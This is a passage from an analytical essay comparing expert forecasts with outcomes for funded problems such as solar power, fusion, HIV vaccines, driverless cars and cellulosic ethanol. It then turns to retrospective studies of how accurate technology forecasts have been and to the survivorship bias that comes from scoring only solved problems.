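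Celera could also use the public project's results, because the public laboratories had adopted the Bermuda Principles in 1996 and released new sequences automatically and quickly. The race pushed the public project to go faster, and in October 1998 its leaders brought their target for the finished sequence forward to the end of 2003. They also decided to produce a rough draft first and completed it in June 2000, a year ahead of schedule according to the Department of Energy's *Research Goals*.

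Better technology probably helped the project finish early, as did competition. In a fact sheet, NHGRI gives part of the credit to the project's deliberate spending on technology, and automated machines greatly increased the amount of DNA each centre could read. Nobody can say how much later the project would have finished without Celera, since the new machines were available to both sides.

Measured from October 1990, the ratio is 0.82 for the original plan and 0.86 for the 1998 plan. Both are below 1, but the forecast errors are modest for such a large project.

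#### What was still missing

The 2003 sequence covered about 99% of the parts of the genome that contain genes, but it had almost 400 gaps and left out roughly 8% of the genome. NHGRI's definition of "finished" required fewer than one error per 10,000 letters and allowed gaps only in regions that the technology of the time could not reliably read.

Many of the missing regions consist of the same sequence repeated many times. A short fragment from such a region fits equally well in many places, like a piece of plain blue sky in a jigsaw puzzle. More laboratories using the same machines would not have helped. NHGRI wrote in 2003 that closing the gaps would take individual research projects and new technologies instead of an industrial-scale effort. Researchers later developed machines that could read many thousands of letters in a single stretch. The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, an international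 group of scientists, used them to sequence the first gapless human genome, published in March 2022, although the cells it came from had no Y chromosome.

If we count 2022 as the solution date, the ratio for the 1990 plan rises from 0.82 to 2.1. The earlier date seems fairer for most purposes, because the missing regions contain few genes and biologists had what they needed in 2003. But it is easier to finish on time if "finished" excludes whatever current technology cannot do. People who cite the project as an early success should also mention that the hardest 8% took another 19 years.

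### Solar power

Solar power differs from the other cases because nobody solved it on a particular day. The problem was to make electricity from sunlight cheap enough to use on a large scale. The best-known predictions are about how many panels the world would install, and they come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments and publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. Analysts measure solar capacity in gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt of panels in full sunshine produces about as much power as a large nuclear reactor.

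In its 2010 outlook, the agency described a scenario in which the world would install less than 10 GW a year and have about 85 GW in total by 2017. DW reported that the actual total was 315 GW higher. The world installed 98.9 GW in 2017 alone, and total capacity had passed 85 GW in 2012. The agency had expected this to take about seven years and it took less than two, so the ratio of actual to expected time is about 0.2.

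The agency repeated the mistake for years. Koomey discusses a graph by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares successive outlooks with actual installations, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook*. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest figures, then projected that annual installations would stay roughly flat. Even in 2018, its main scenario projected a decline to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The industry installed about 600 GW in 2024.

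#### Subsidies and learning by doing

From 2000, Germany guaranteed that owners of solar panels could sell their electricity for 20 years at a fixed price well above the market price. Other countries introduced similar schemes. Electricity customers and taxpayers paid for a large market before solar power could compete without help, and manufacturers, especially in China, built bigger factories to supply it.

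As companies made more panels, they learned to make them more cheaply. They wasted less silicon, sped up their production lines and raised the share of sunlight that each panel converts. Economists call this learning by doing. For solar panels, the price has historically fallen by about 20% each time the total quantity ever made has doubled. If total production grows from *Q*₀ to *Q*, the rule gives

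new price = old price × 0.8^(number of doublings), where the number of doublings is log₂(*Q*/*Q*₀)

This rule shows why the agency's error reinforced itself. The world had about 40 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2010. Growth to only 85 GW by 2017 would have been 1.1 doublings, for which the rule predicts a 22% fall in price. Capacity actually grew to about 400 GW, which is 3.3 doublings and implies a fall of 52%. Someone who expects few installations will also expect high prices, which will seem to justify the low forecast. In reality, subsidies increased sales, which lowered prices, which increased sales again.

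Panel prices fell more than this rule predicts, so learning by doing isn't a complete explanation. Researchers also improved the technology in laboratories, and silicon became much cheaper after a shortage ended. These causes are hard to separate because they operated at the same time.

#### Does it matter that the outlooks were scenarios?

The agency can fairly object to having its outlooks treated simply as failed expert predictions. Its main projections described what would happen under policies that governments had already adopted or announced. It did not present them as forecasts, and it did not rule out that governments might later introduce new subsidies.

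The assumption of unchanged policies excuses only part of the error, because falling prices lead people to buy more panels even when the law stays the same. The agency's medium-term forecasts were also too low. In 2016 it raised the one for renewables by 13%. According to RenewEconomy, a group of critics calculated that the new figures still implied a peak in solar installations that year. Installations reached another record in 2017.

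Commercial forecasters, who can't use the same defence, also underestimated solar. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to level off at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. By the time the article appeared in 2021, annual installations had already reached about 135 GW. In 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF forecast 124 to 157 GW for 2021, and by late 2021 it had raised this to between 160 and 209 GW. These errors are much smaller than those in the agency's long-range scenarios, so the scenario method probably accounts for much of the difference.

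The outlooks are a clear example of constant-effort forecasting, and they make solar the best support so far for the idea that forecasters err by leaving out future effort. In April 2025 pv magazine described a study of every outlook from 1993 to 2022, which allows a rough comparison with less dramatic quantities. The study found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its projections for solar were far too low.

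But this comparison doesn't show that funding made the difference. Governments have also spent heavily on nuclear power, yet critics quoted by DW say the agency was too optimistic about it. The agency's errors may have more to do with how fast each technology was growing than with how much money it received.

We also can't assume that the error in the agency's 2010 outlook still applies. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) reports that the agency's 2024 outlook showed solar generation quadrupling by 2030 and becoming the world's largest source of electricity by 2033. Multiplying these figures by the 2010 error would correct for a mistake that the agency has already at least partly fixed.

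### What the cases have in common

The table gives the forecasts that are precise enough to score.

| Forecast | Made | Date predicted | Date reached | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fauci: vaccine ready to use | March 2020 | March to September 2021 at the earliest | December 2020 | 0.78 to 0.52 |
| Kane and colleagues' experts: vaccine for the general public | June–July 2020 | September or October 2021 | April 2021 | 0.7 to 0.6 |
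| McDonnell and colleagues: non-emergency approval | October 2020 | End of April 2021 | December 2020 | 0.4 to 0.3 |
| Genome project's original plan | 1990 | End of 2005 | April 2003 (gapless: March 2022) | 0.82 (2.1) |
| Genome project's revised plan | October 1998 | End of 2003 | April 2003 | 0.86 |
| IEA's 2010 scenario: 85 GW of solar | November 2010 | 2017 | 2012 | About 0.2 |

People already had good reason to think that each of these problems could be solved. Solar cells had worked since the 1950s, and by 1990 biologists knew how to read DNA, so the remaining work was mostly to scale up and cut costs. The vaccine was less certain because, although experimental vaccines against related viruses had shown promise, no coronavirus vaccine for humans had ever reached the market. The experts in Kane and colleagues' survey gave a 40% chance that the first large North American trial would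 fail to show that its vaccine worked. They were probably right to allow for some chance of failure, so the early result doesn't prove that their probabilities were bad.

Success was also easy to measure. Researchers could count infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers, count errors per 10,000 letters of DNA, or track the price of solar panels per watt. Funders could therefore back several competitors and see which succeeded. This approach helps less when people disagree about what counts as a solution.

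Most importantly, much of the work could be done in parallel. Vaccine companies could run trials while building up production, laboratories could sequence different parts of the genome, and solar manufacturers could build several factories at once. Extra money shortens this kind of project because it pays for more work to happen at the same time. It helped much less with the repetitive regions of the genome, where researchers first had to invent a better way of reading DNA.

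## Which well-funded problems took longer than forecast?

Nuclear fusion, an HIV vaccine, driverless cars and ethanol from inedible plants were also well known and well funded, but unlike COVID-19 vaccines or solar power, they came late or have not come at all. These four cases are included because they disappointed people, so we can't use them to estimate how often funded problems run late. They are more useful for finding out who made the failed forecasts and whether those people got the funding they were counting on.

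### Controlled fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel one another, so most designs heat the fuel to above 100 million degrees Celsius to make them join. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles that no solid container can hold. Most researchers confine it with magnets, often in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak.

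In August 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, chairing the first United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion "within the next two decades" (Jacquinot, 2009, *Fusion history beyond the fiascos*). TIME reported that he expected useful electricity by 1975. Some scientists thought him highly optimistic, it added, but he insisted he was being conservative. Amasa Bishop, who ran the American programme in the 1950s, also hoped for a full-scale power-producing device "within the next decade or two", according to ITER's *When fusion was almost there*.

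Other leading physicists expected a much longer wait. At the second conference, in 1958, Edward Teller compared the state of fusion to that of flying about a century earlier. He thought fusion power might not be economical before the end of the twentieth century. Nobody has yet supplied electricity from fusion, so Teller has been right so far, although he didn't predict when it would arrive. Bhabha made his prediction 71 years ago, so its forecast ratio is at least 3.5.

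Fusion researchers can reasonably argue that their forecast dates assumed budgets they never received. The best evidence is *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), published by ERDA, the federal energy research agency of the time. The plan describes five levels of effort. At the lowest, a practical fusion system "might never be built". The planners aimed for a demonstration power plant in 1998 at the middle level and around 1990 at the highest. They put the total cost at roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars.

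*Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) lists the yearly budgets. With Rowberg's adjustment for inflation, the $15 billion in 1978 dollars is about $37 billion in 2000 dollars. Congress provided about $11 billion, or 30% of that, from 1978 to 1998. For 1990, even the second-lowest option, which aimed only at a plant in the early twenty-first century, required $613 million in 1978 dollars, and Congress gave about $170 million. A 1980 law set 2000 as the date for a demonstration reactor, but Congress never appropriated enough money to meet that date.

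Funding again fell short after the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990) proposed a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040. Its plan needed an immediate rise in funding, but the next year's budget fell by a fifth. It would be unfair to score these dates as if Congress had funded the plan, and nobody knows whether they could have been met if it had.

However, a lack of funding is a weaker defence for the physics. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the programme, told Congress that it might show fusion to be scientifically feasible by 1980 if it had adequate funding. Scientific feasibility roughly meant break-even, the point at which the plasma releases as much energy as it took to heat. Congress then raised the annual budget more than sixfold in real terms between 1972 and 1977, and paid for a large new tokamak that it expected to reach break-even. By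 the end of the 1990s, the best tokamaks had produced only about 60% as much power as was used to heat the plasma. The commission never defined "adequate", so its defenders can still say that the increase was too small.

An American laboratory passed break-even in 2022, using lasers instead of magnets. If that result counts, the ratio for the 1971 forecast is about 5.7. The experiment was still far from a power station. According to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), it released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, while the lasers used about 422 megajoules of electricity. A power station must also run for long periods, withstand radiation that damages its walls, and breed some of its tritium, which is very rare in nature.

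ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, was due to start in the mid-2010s. Engineers then found cracks in the cooling pipes of its heat shield and had to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe, as Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026) reports. The ITER organization now expects first plasma in 2034 and energy-producing reactions in 2039, according to WKMS's *Fusion power inches closer as Tennessee issues nation’s first license* (2026).

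Private companies promise to be much faster. They raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Helion Energy says it will supply Microsoft with electricity in 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which has raised $4 billion, plans to switch on a nearly complete test machine in 2027 and connect a power plant to the grid in the early 2030s (Khaleej Times, *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura*, 2026). About 70% of fusion firms expect the private sector to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s (Banks, *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*, 2026).

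Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, thinks a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s but expects commercial reactors only around mid-century. It is too early to say who is right. At least some of these companies have much of the money they asked for, so a lack of funding would be a weaker explanation if they miss their dates.

### An HIV vaccine

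On 23 April 1984 the US government announced that its scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. Its briefing paper, *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), predicted that "within two years, a vaccine should be ready for clinical testing". Margaret Heckler, the health secretary, repeated the figure at the press conference. The science journalist Judith Randal, a columnist for MIT Technology Review, doubted it at the time, according to the magazine. In a later interview, reproduced by National History Day, Heckler said she had simply asked Robert Gallo, the virologist whose work she was announcing, and "he said two years".

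The 1984 forecast was that an HIV vaccine would be ready for testing by 1986, though people often remember it as a promise of a finished vaccine. The first American trial in volunteers opened in August 1987, 3.3 years after the announcement, so the ratio of actual to forecast time is about 1.7, a moderate error. The much bigger disappointment is that there is still no approved vaccine after 42 years, but the forecast gave no date for one. If it were read as predicting a working vaccine within five years, the ratio would already be above 8.

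The biology of the virus, rather than a lack of money, explains the wait. By the late 2000s governments, charities and companies were spending more than $800 million a year on HIV vaccine research. Most vaccines prepare the immune system to respond as it does in a natural recovery, but almost nobody's immune system clears HIV. The virus mutates often as it copies itself, so a single patient soon carries many slightly different variants. Sugar molecules cover much of the surface protein that antibodies need to bind to. HIV also inserts its genes into the DNA of long-lived immune cells and can remain hidden there for life, so a vaccine has very little time to work. Heckler said the difficulty with the virus's replication "had not ever entered the picture before".

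Researchers have since run several large trials of HIV vaccines. In a Thai trial with more than 16,000 volunteers, reported in 2009, the vaccinated group had 31% fewer infections, which was too weak an effect for approval. Scientists tested a modified version in South Africa but stopped in 2020 because it did not work. A different vaccine, from Johnson & Johnson, failed in a trial among African women in 2021. In January 2023 the company ended Mosaico, a phase 3 trial of a similar vaccine in Europe and the Americas, because that vaccine did not work either. Many researchers have gone back to small early trials, in which they give a series of different injections meant to train the immune system, step by step, to make rare antibodies that block many strains.

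Most people recover from COVID-19, and vaccine developers already knew which protein to target. Extra money let companies test many versions of a basically sound idea. HIV vaccine researchers also tested many candidates, but nobody knew what kind of immune response would protect people, so the candidates could all fail for the same reason.

### Driverless cars

In September 2016 John Zimmer, a founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that a fully autonomous fleet would provide most Lyft rides "within five years" (reprinted in Pushing Pixels' *Hindsight 2021*, 2021). Also in 2016, Anthony Foxx, the US transport secretary, said that fully autonomous cars would be everywhere by 2021, according to The NESS's *Where’s My Self-Driving Car?* (2021). Quartz reports that Volvo promised a self-driving model for 2021, and that Carlos Ghosn, the head of Renault-Nissan, expected autonomous city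 driving by 2020 and a driverless car "probably" by 2025. In 2018 Waymo, Google's sister company, spoke of 20,000 cars making up to a million trips a day in the near future, according to GearBrain (2020).

Self-driving car companies had plenty of money. The Brookings Institution counted about $80 billion of investment in the field between 2014 and 2017. The variety of road conditions held them up. A car can learn ordinary driving fairly quickly and still fail in fog, at roadworks, or when a police officer waves it through a red light. Proving that a car is safe also takes a long time. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for every road death, so a company needs an immense amount of driving to show that its cars kill fewer people. When Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, delayed its San Francisco service in 2019, its chief executive said it needed many more miles of testing, according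 to Emerj. Hagerty's *Self-driving cars seem further away than ever* reports that Waymo's chief executive had said autonomy in all weathers might never happen.

Several companies gave up, including Uber, which sold its driverless unit in December 2020, and General Motors, which stopped funding Cruise's taxis in 2024. Waymo continued, and in October 2020 it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. That is roughly 57,000 rides a day, about 6% of the million a day that Waymo had mentioned in 2018.

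Zimmer predicted that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides, and Foxx predicted that they would be everywhere. Neither has happened after ten years, so both ratios are at least 2. The forecasts were about right by a weaker standard, that the public could hail a driverless car somewhere, which Waymo met in 2020.

Brad Templeton, a writer and consultant who once advised Google's car project, prefers the first standard. In *2019 Results for the Autonomous Car Industry*, he argues that only people who knew little about the technology, or who dreamed of a far more advanced AI, expected robot cars everywhere by 2020. This is partly fair, since Foxx was a politician and Zimmer ran a ride-hailing company, but it doesn't apply to Waymo, which had as much experience as anyone. It is also risky to decide who was well informed after seeing whose predictions came true. Henrik Christensen,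 a roboticist at the University of California San Diego, predicted in 2017 that children born that year would never get to drive a car. They turn 16 in 2033, so it is too early to judge his prediction.

### Cellulosic ethanol

Ordinary American ethanol comes from maize kernels, whose starch turns easily into sugar. Cellulosic ethanol comes from stalks, grasses and wood, so farmers could produce fuel without using up food. In December 2007 Congress required fuel suppliers to use 100 million gallons of cellulosic fuel in 2010, 500 million in 2012 and 16 billion in 2022. The 2022 figure was part of a requirement of 36 billion gallons for all renewable fuels (Congressional Research Service, 2022). These requirements guaranteed producers a market, and producers also got federal grants, loan guarantees and, from 2009, a tax credit of $1.01 a gallon.

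Cellulose is also made of sugar, but the sugar is hard to reach because it is locked in long, tightly packed chains bound up with lignin, the tough material that keeps plants upright and protects them from rot. Producers have to break this structure down with heat, chemicals and enzymes before yeast can ferment the sugar. The process worked in laboratories, but at a high price. In full-sized factories, dirty and uneven bales of crop waste jammed the machinery, and the enzymes stayed expensive. DuPont opened a large plant in Iowa in 2015 and gave it up two years later.

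The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers the programme, had to cut the required volumes repeatedly. It set the final cellulosic figure for 2020 at 510 million gallons, compared with 10.5 billion in the law. According to Biofuels Digest's *EPA releases renewable fuel volumes*, the figure for 2022 was 630 million gallons, 4% of the original 16 billion. Nearly all of this was fuel other than ethanol, because the agency had started to count gas from landfills and manure towards the total.

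Its short-range forecasts were also too high. AFPM (2023), a refiners' association, estimated 2023 production at 759 million gallons, below the requirement of 840 million. The refiners wanted a waiver, so they had a reason to stress the shortfall, but production fell short again in 2024. In July 2025, EPA (2025) partly waived the 2024 requirement, which it had based on a projection of 1.09 billion gallons.

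If we count the gas, suppliers took until about 2020 to reach the 500 million gallons due in 2012, a ratio of 2.6. For the 16 billion gallons due in 2022, the lower bound on the ratio is only 1.3 because the deadline is recent. This bound greatly understates the failure and will continue to do so for decades.

A volume set by law is also a weaker forecast than the others. Congress wanted to create an industry and gave the agency power to lower the volumes if production fell short, so it must have considered a shortfall possible. The comparison with solar power is still useful because governments guaranteed a market for both. Solar panels already worked, and manufacturers cut costs by making more of them. Ethanol producers had no reliable factory to copy, so they had few chances to cut costs this way.

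### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Made | Date predicted | Outcome by December 2026 | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha: electricity from fusion | 1955 | 1975 | Not reached | At least 3.5 |
| Atomic Energy Commission: fusion scientifically feasible | 1971 | 1980 | 2022, with lasers | 5.7 |
| ERDA: demonstration fusion plant | 1976 | 1998 | Not reached; Congress withheld most of the money | Not a fair test |
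| US government: HIV vaccine ready for testing | 1984 | 1986 | 1987 | 1.7 |
| Zimmer: most Lyft rides driverless | 2016 | 2021 | Not reached | At least 2.0 |
| US law: 500 million gallons of cellulosic fuel | 2007 | 2012 | About 2020, mostly gas | 2.6 |
| US law: 16 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel | 2007 | 2022 | Not reached | At least 1.3 |

Every scorable ratio is above 1, which contradicts the idea that experts are reliably too pessimistic about famous, funded problems. But hardly any of the forecasts came from disinterested experts. Most of the forecasters in the table were running a programme, raising capital or announcing a policy.

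### How the search for money produces early dates

People who need funding have a reason to promise quick results. A fusion start-up that expects its first earnings "around 2050" will struggle to interest investors. Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation from September 2026, reports warnings from industry insiders that companies make wildly optimistic claims as they compete for funds. Some experts fear that these promises will eventually destroy confidence in the whole field.

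Forecasts can be too optimistic even if everybody is honest. Suppose five teams propose to solve a problem that would take any of them 10 years. They estimate 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 years, which average to the correct 10. If the funder picks the team with the shortest estimate, the approved project will take about 1.7 times as long as forecast. The public hears mostly about approved projects, so researchers seem to be always late. This effect should be stronger where more teams compete, so it may be worst for the most attractive problems.

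Funders don't always reward early dates, though, as the history of American fusion shows. In 1974 officials told Congress that a demonstration reactor would come in the late 1990s rather than the mid-1990s, and a congressional committee responded by authorising more money. Two years later the committee heard that the date had been pushed back to between 2005 and 2010. It called this unacceptable but again added funds, because energy was scarce and Congress wanted a solution. By 1984 officials were saying that practical fusion was 40 to 50 years away, and oil was less of a worry. Rowberg thinks support declined after this turning point, when people realised that fusion would take decades. Researchers who remembered the 1980s would have had good reason not to mention a long timetable.

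Asking for money doesn't always lead to a forecast that is too early. The planners of the Human Genome Project were also asking Congress for money, and the project still finished ahead of their date. They already had a working method, and planners who have one can probably leave a little slack in the schedule because the project will look credible anyway.

These incentives tend to make insiders who want bigger budgets predict early dates. Outside analysts who assume that budgets will stay flat tend to predict late ones, which is why constant-effort forecasts of solar power were too slow. Expert forecasts for the same problem can therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on which experts are asked.

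### Evidence from large projects

The largest body of evidence on optimistic promises comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer who studies big projects such as railways, dams and Olympic Games. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, his database covers more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. Flyvbjerg and Gardner report in *How Big Things Get Done* that nearly 48% of the projects finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

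Fewer than one in five of the projects that kept to their budgets also kept to their schedules, so even planners who predict costs well often get the date wrong. These percentages count any overrun, so we can't use them to work out the typical forecast ratio. The database also includes only approved projects, with no comparison group of modest projects that nobody had to sell. Flyvbjerg's figures support the view that people promise too much for large, funded projects, but they can't show that funding is the cause.

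Two common explanations for overly optimistic forecasts are the planning fallacy, an honest tendency to imagine that everything will go smoothly, and strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters knowingly skew their forecasts to win approval. The blog Conversable Economist (2021) discusses remedies that suit each. Planners can base their estimates on how similar projects turned out, which should help against honest optimism. Institutions can reward accurate forecasters and penalise inaccurate ones, which should help against deliberate misrepresentation.

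Flyvbjerg's numbers may not apply to open problems. Engineers know that a bridge can stand and roughly which steps come next, but a scientist looking for an HIV vaccine doesn't know whether one is possible or how to make it. The numbers could understate delays in research, since a project that nobody knows how to finish has more ways to be late and may never finish. They could also overstate them, because a discovery can remove years of work, as nuclear fission did for Szilard, whereas a clever idea won't let builders pour concrete in a tenth of the planned time. Research probably varies more in both directions, and we can't work out its typical delay from the database.

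Most large research programmes involve both construction and unsolved scientific problems. ITER's cracked pipes are a construction problem, like many in Flyvbjerg's database. The American tokamak of the 1970s had a scientific problem, because engineers succeeded in building it but its plasma produced less energy than was needed to heat it.

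## What do complete sets of forecasts show?

People remember COVID-19 vaccines and solar power because they came earlier than predicted, and fusion because it is late. To learn how accurate experts usually are, researchers have to collect forecasts regardless of how they turned out and check every one. The few who have tried this did not, on the whole, find that experts are too pessimistic, but each scoring method hides some errors and exaggerates others.

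### Why lists of solved problems mislead

Suppose experts forecast that each of 100 open problems will take 20 years to solve, and that this is an unbiased median, so researchers solve half of the problems sooner and half later. After 20 years they have solved about 50, all sooner than predicted. Anyone who lists only the solved problems will conclude that the experts were far too pessimistic, because the list leaves out the other 50, which are late.

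This distortion fades slowly. The table shows the same 100 problems over a longer period, assuming that researchers have the same chance of solving any open problem in any year. If the median time to a solution is 20 years, that chance is about 3.4%, and the share solved after *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/20).

| Years since the forecast | Problems solved | Solved early | Share of solutions that came early | Median forecast ratio of the solved problems |
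|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 29 | 100% | 0.23 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 0.42 |
| 40 | 75 | 50 | 67% | 0.68 |
| 60 | 88 | 50 | 57% | 0.83 |
| 80 | 94 | 50 | 53% | 0.91 |

The true median ratio of actual to predicted time is 1 in every row. Yet even after 40 years, twice the predicted time, two out of three solutions have come earlier than predicted, which makes the experts look too pessimistic. The distortion is greatest for recent forecasts, which include most forecasts about AI.

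If someone wrote down the whole list of problems at the start, statisticians can correct for this with the Kaplan–Meier estimate. For each ratio at which a problem was solved, from lowest to highest, they calculate the share of problems still open and under observation at that ratio that remained open just after it. They multiply these shares together as they go, and the median is the ratio at which the running product falls to one half.

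For example, suppose researchers have solved four of ten problems, at ratios of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.5. Of the six unsolved problems, two have only reached 0.5 because their forecasts are recent, and four have reached 2. The solved problems have a median of 0.7, which suggests that the experts were too pessimistic. But the product for all ten problems is 9/10 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5, or about 0.51, so more than half would still be open at a ratio of 2, and the experts were much too optimistic.

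### Old forecasts, scored by date

The largest collections of checked technology forecasts began as work for the US Department of Defense, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. Analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, took old forecasts from academic, industry and government documents, discarded the vague ones, and looked for evidence of whether and when each predicted event had happened. The original study had 310 verified forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). For an extension in 2012, the analysts found 2,092 forecasts specific enough to check and verified 1,055 of them.

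A forecast counted as successful if the event came within 30% of the predicted waiting time, meaning a forecast ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. A ten-year forecast could therefore be up to three years early or late. By this standard, about 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with only 14% of longer-range forecasts.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two, the method and how far ahead the forecast was made, significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, gave the most accurate dates. Forecasts based on expert opinion included the highest number of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods for predicting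 when.

They also found that forecasters overestimated the waiting time about as often as they underestimated it. This is the most direct check of the pessimism claim in any of these collections, but it covers only events that have happened. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up by a member of the same team, defines the timing error as the gap between the predicted date and the date on which the event occurred. The comparison therefore excludes predictions that are overdue and still unfulfilled.

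Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 predicted events have happened, 30 early and 30 late, and that the other 40 are overdue. The measurable errors are evenly split between early and late, but forecasters were too optimistic about 70 of the 100 events. An even split among the events that happened is therefore a sign of some optimism overall.

The follow-up covered only forecasts for ten or more years ahead. Mullins took 761 assessable forecasts from 16 documents, published between 1964 and 2000, and verified 57% of them. The subjects included population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Forecasts with the wrong timing were again as likely to be too early as too late, and forecasts based on trends were again more accurate than those based on expert opinion. But this time, forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those for ten. Mullins could not build a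 model that predicted which forecasts would succeed, so most of what makes a forecast accurate must be either luck or something the team did not record.

Neither study recorded funding. The follow-up recorded each forecast's method, time frame, place of origin, the region it was about, publication type and subject. The earlier study recorded nine attributes, including the maturity and complexity of the technology. Neither study can therefore test the comparative claim, although researchers could in principle add estimates of spending to the same forecasts.

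Muehlhauser, who commissioned the follow-up for Open Philanthropy, found it hard to learn much from it, partly because a forecaster can get a high score by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will keep growing. Measuring skill requires comparing the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as a poll of educated people or a straight line through past data, and old forecasts seldom come with one. Both studies compared forecasts with random guesses instead, which Muehlhauser did not find convincing. Another problem is that the original forecasters rarely expected anyone to check their predictions. When Muehlhauser published his review in 2019, he had not found any large and varied collection of long-range forecasts without these faults.

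### Old forecasts, scored by a deadline

Some researchers have asked only whether a technology existed by the year the forecaster named. The best-known list of such forecasts is in *The Year 2000* (1967), by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It contains 100 innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight experts rate every item, so the results include the failed forecasts. The panel gave high marks to the pervasive use of computers in business and to cheap worldwide communication, and very low marks to months-long human hibernation and to mining with nuclear explosives.

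The panel judged about 45% of the forecasts to be accurate. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) argues that Kahn and Wiener probably expected 90–95% to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. This is somewhat uncertain, because they also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Either way, these two leading professionals expected much more progress than occurred.

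Kott and Perconti got a more favorable result for military technology in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*. They extracted 81 statements about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), so each statement got four to ten ratings. The average rating was 0.76. A technology counted as available if any country had a fully tested system, a company was selling it, or someone was using it even experimentally.

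The gap between this 76% and the Tauri Group's 14% for long-range forecasts comes at least partly from the scoring. If someone in 1995 predicted a technology for 2020, the Tauri Group counted the forecast as correct only if the technology appeared between about 2012 and 2028. Kott and Perconti gave the forecast full marks if the technology appeared at any time up to 2020, even in 1999, four years after the forecast instead of 25. Albright's panel also judged whether an innovation had arrived, not whether it had arrived much earlier than predicted. Scoring of this kind counts overly optimistic forecasts as errors but misses overly pessimistic ones.

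These lists also leave out evidence that would support the view that experts are too pessimistic. They contain almost only things that somebody expected to happen. An expert who considers a technology impossible seldom writes down a date for it, so Rutherford's kind of mistake hardly ever gets into the data. Kott and Perconti say that perhaps the most serious limitation of their study is that they did not count technologies that appeared by 2020 but that none of the forecasters had foreseen. The collections are good evidence that enthusiasts promise too much, but we can learn little from them about sceptics.

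Forecasts about computing and related technologies were more accurate than those in other fields. In the military forecasts, the 38 statements about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. In the 1967 list, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were accurate, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, but could not explain the difference from their data.

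Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers had been getting better and cheaper for years, so forecasters had a trend to extend. Heavy spending on electronics may have sustained that trend, but none of these studies measured it. Governments also spent heavily on missiles and aircraft, so money alone would not be a good explanation.

### Forecasts of energy costs

The best support for the pessimism claim comes from research on energy. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared past forecasts with actual costs in 2019. Some of the forecasts came from expert elicitations, structured surveys that ask specialists for a best guess and a range of possible values. The researchers produced the others by extrapolating from the data available in an earlier year. They used two types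 of formula, one assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of total production, as with solar panels, and the other that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year.

Forecasts from experts and formulas could be compared with true costs for six technologies, which CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists as nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which split water to make hydrogen. The formulas' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. But both sets of forecasts underestimated how fast costs would fall. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the median forecast was too high for five of the six.

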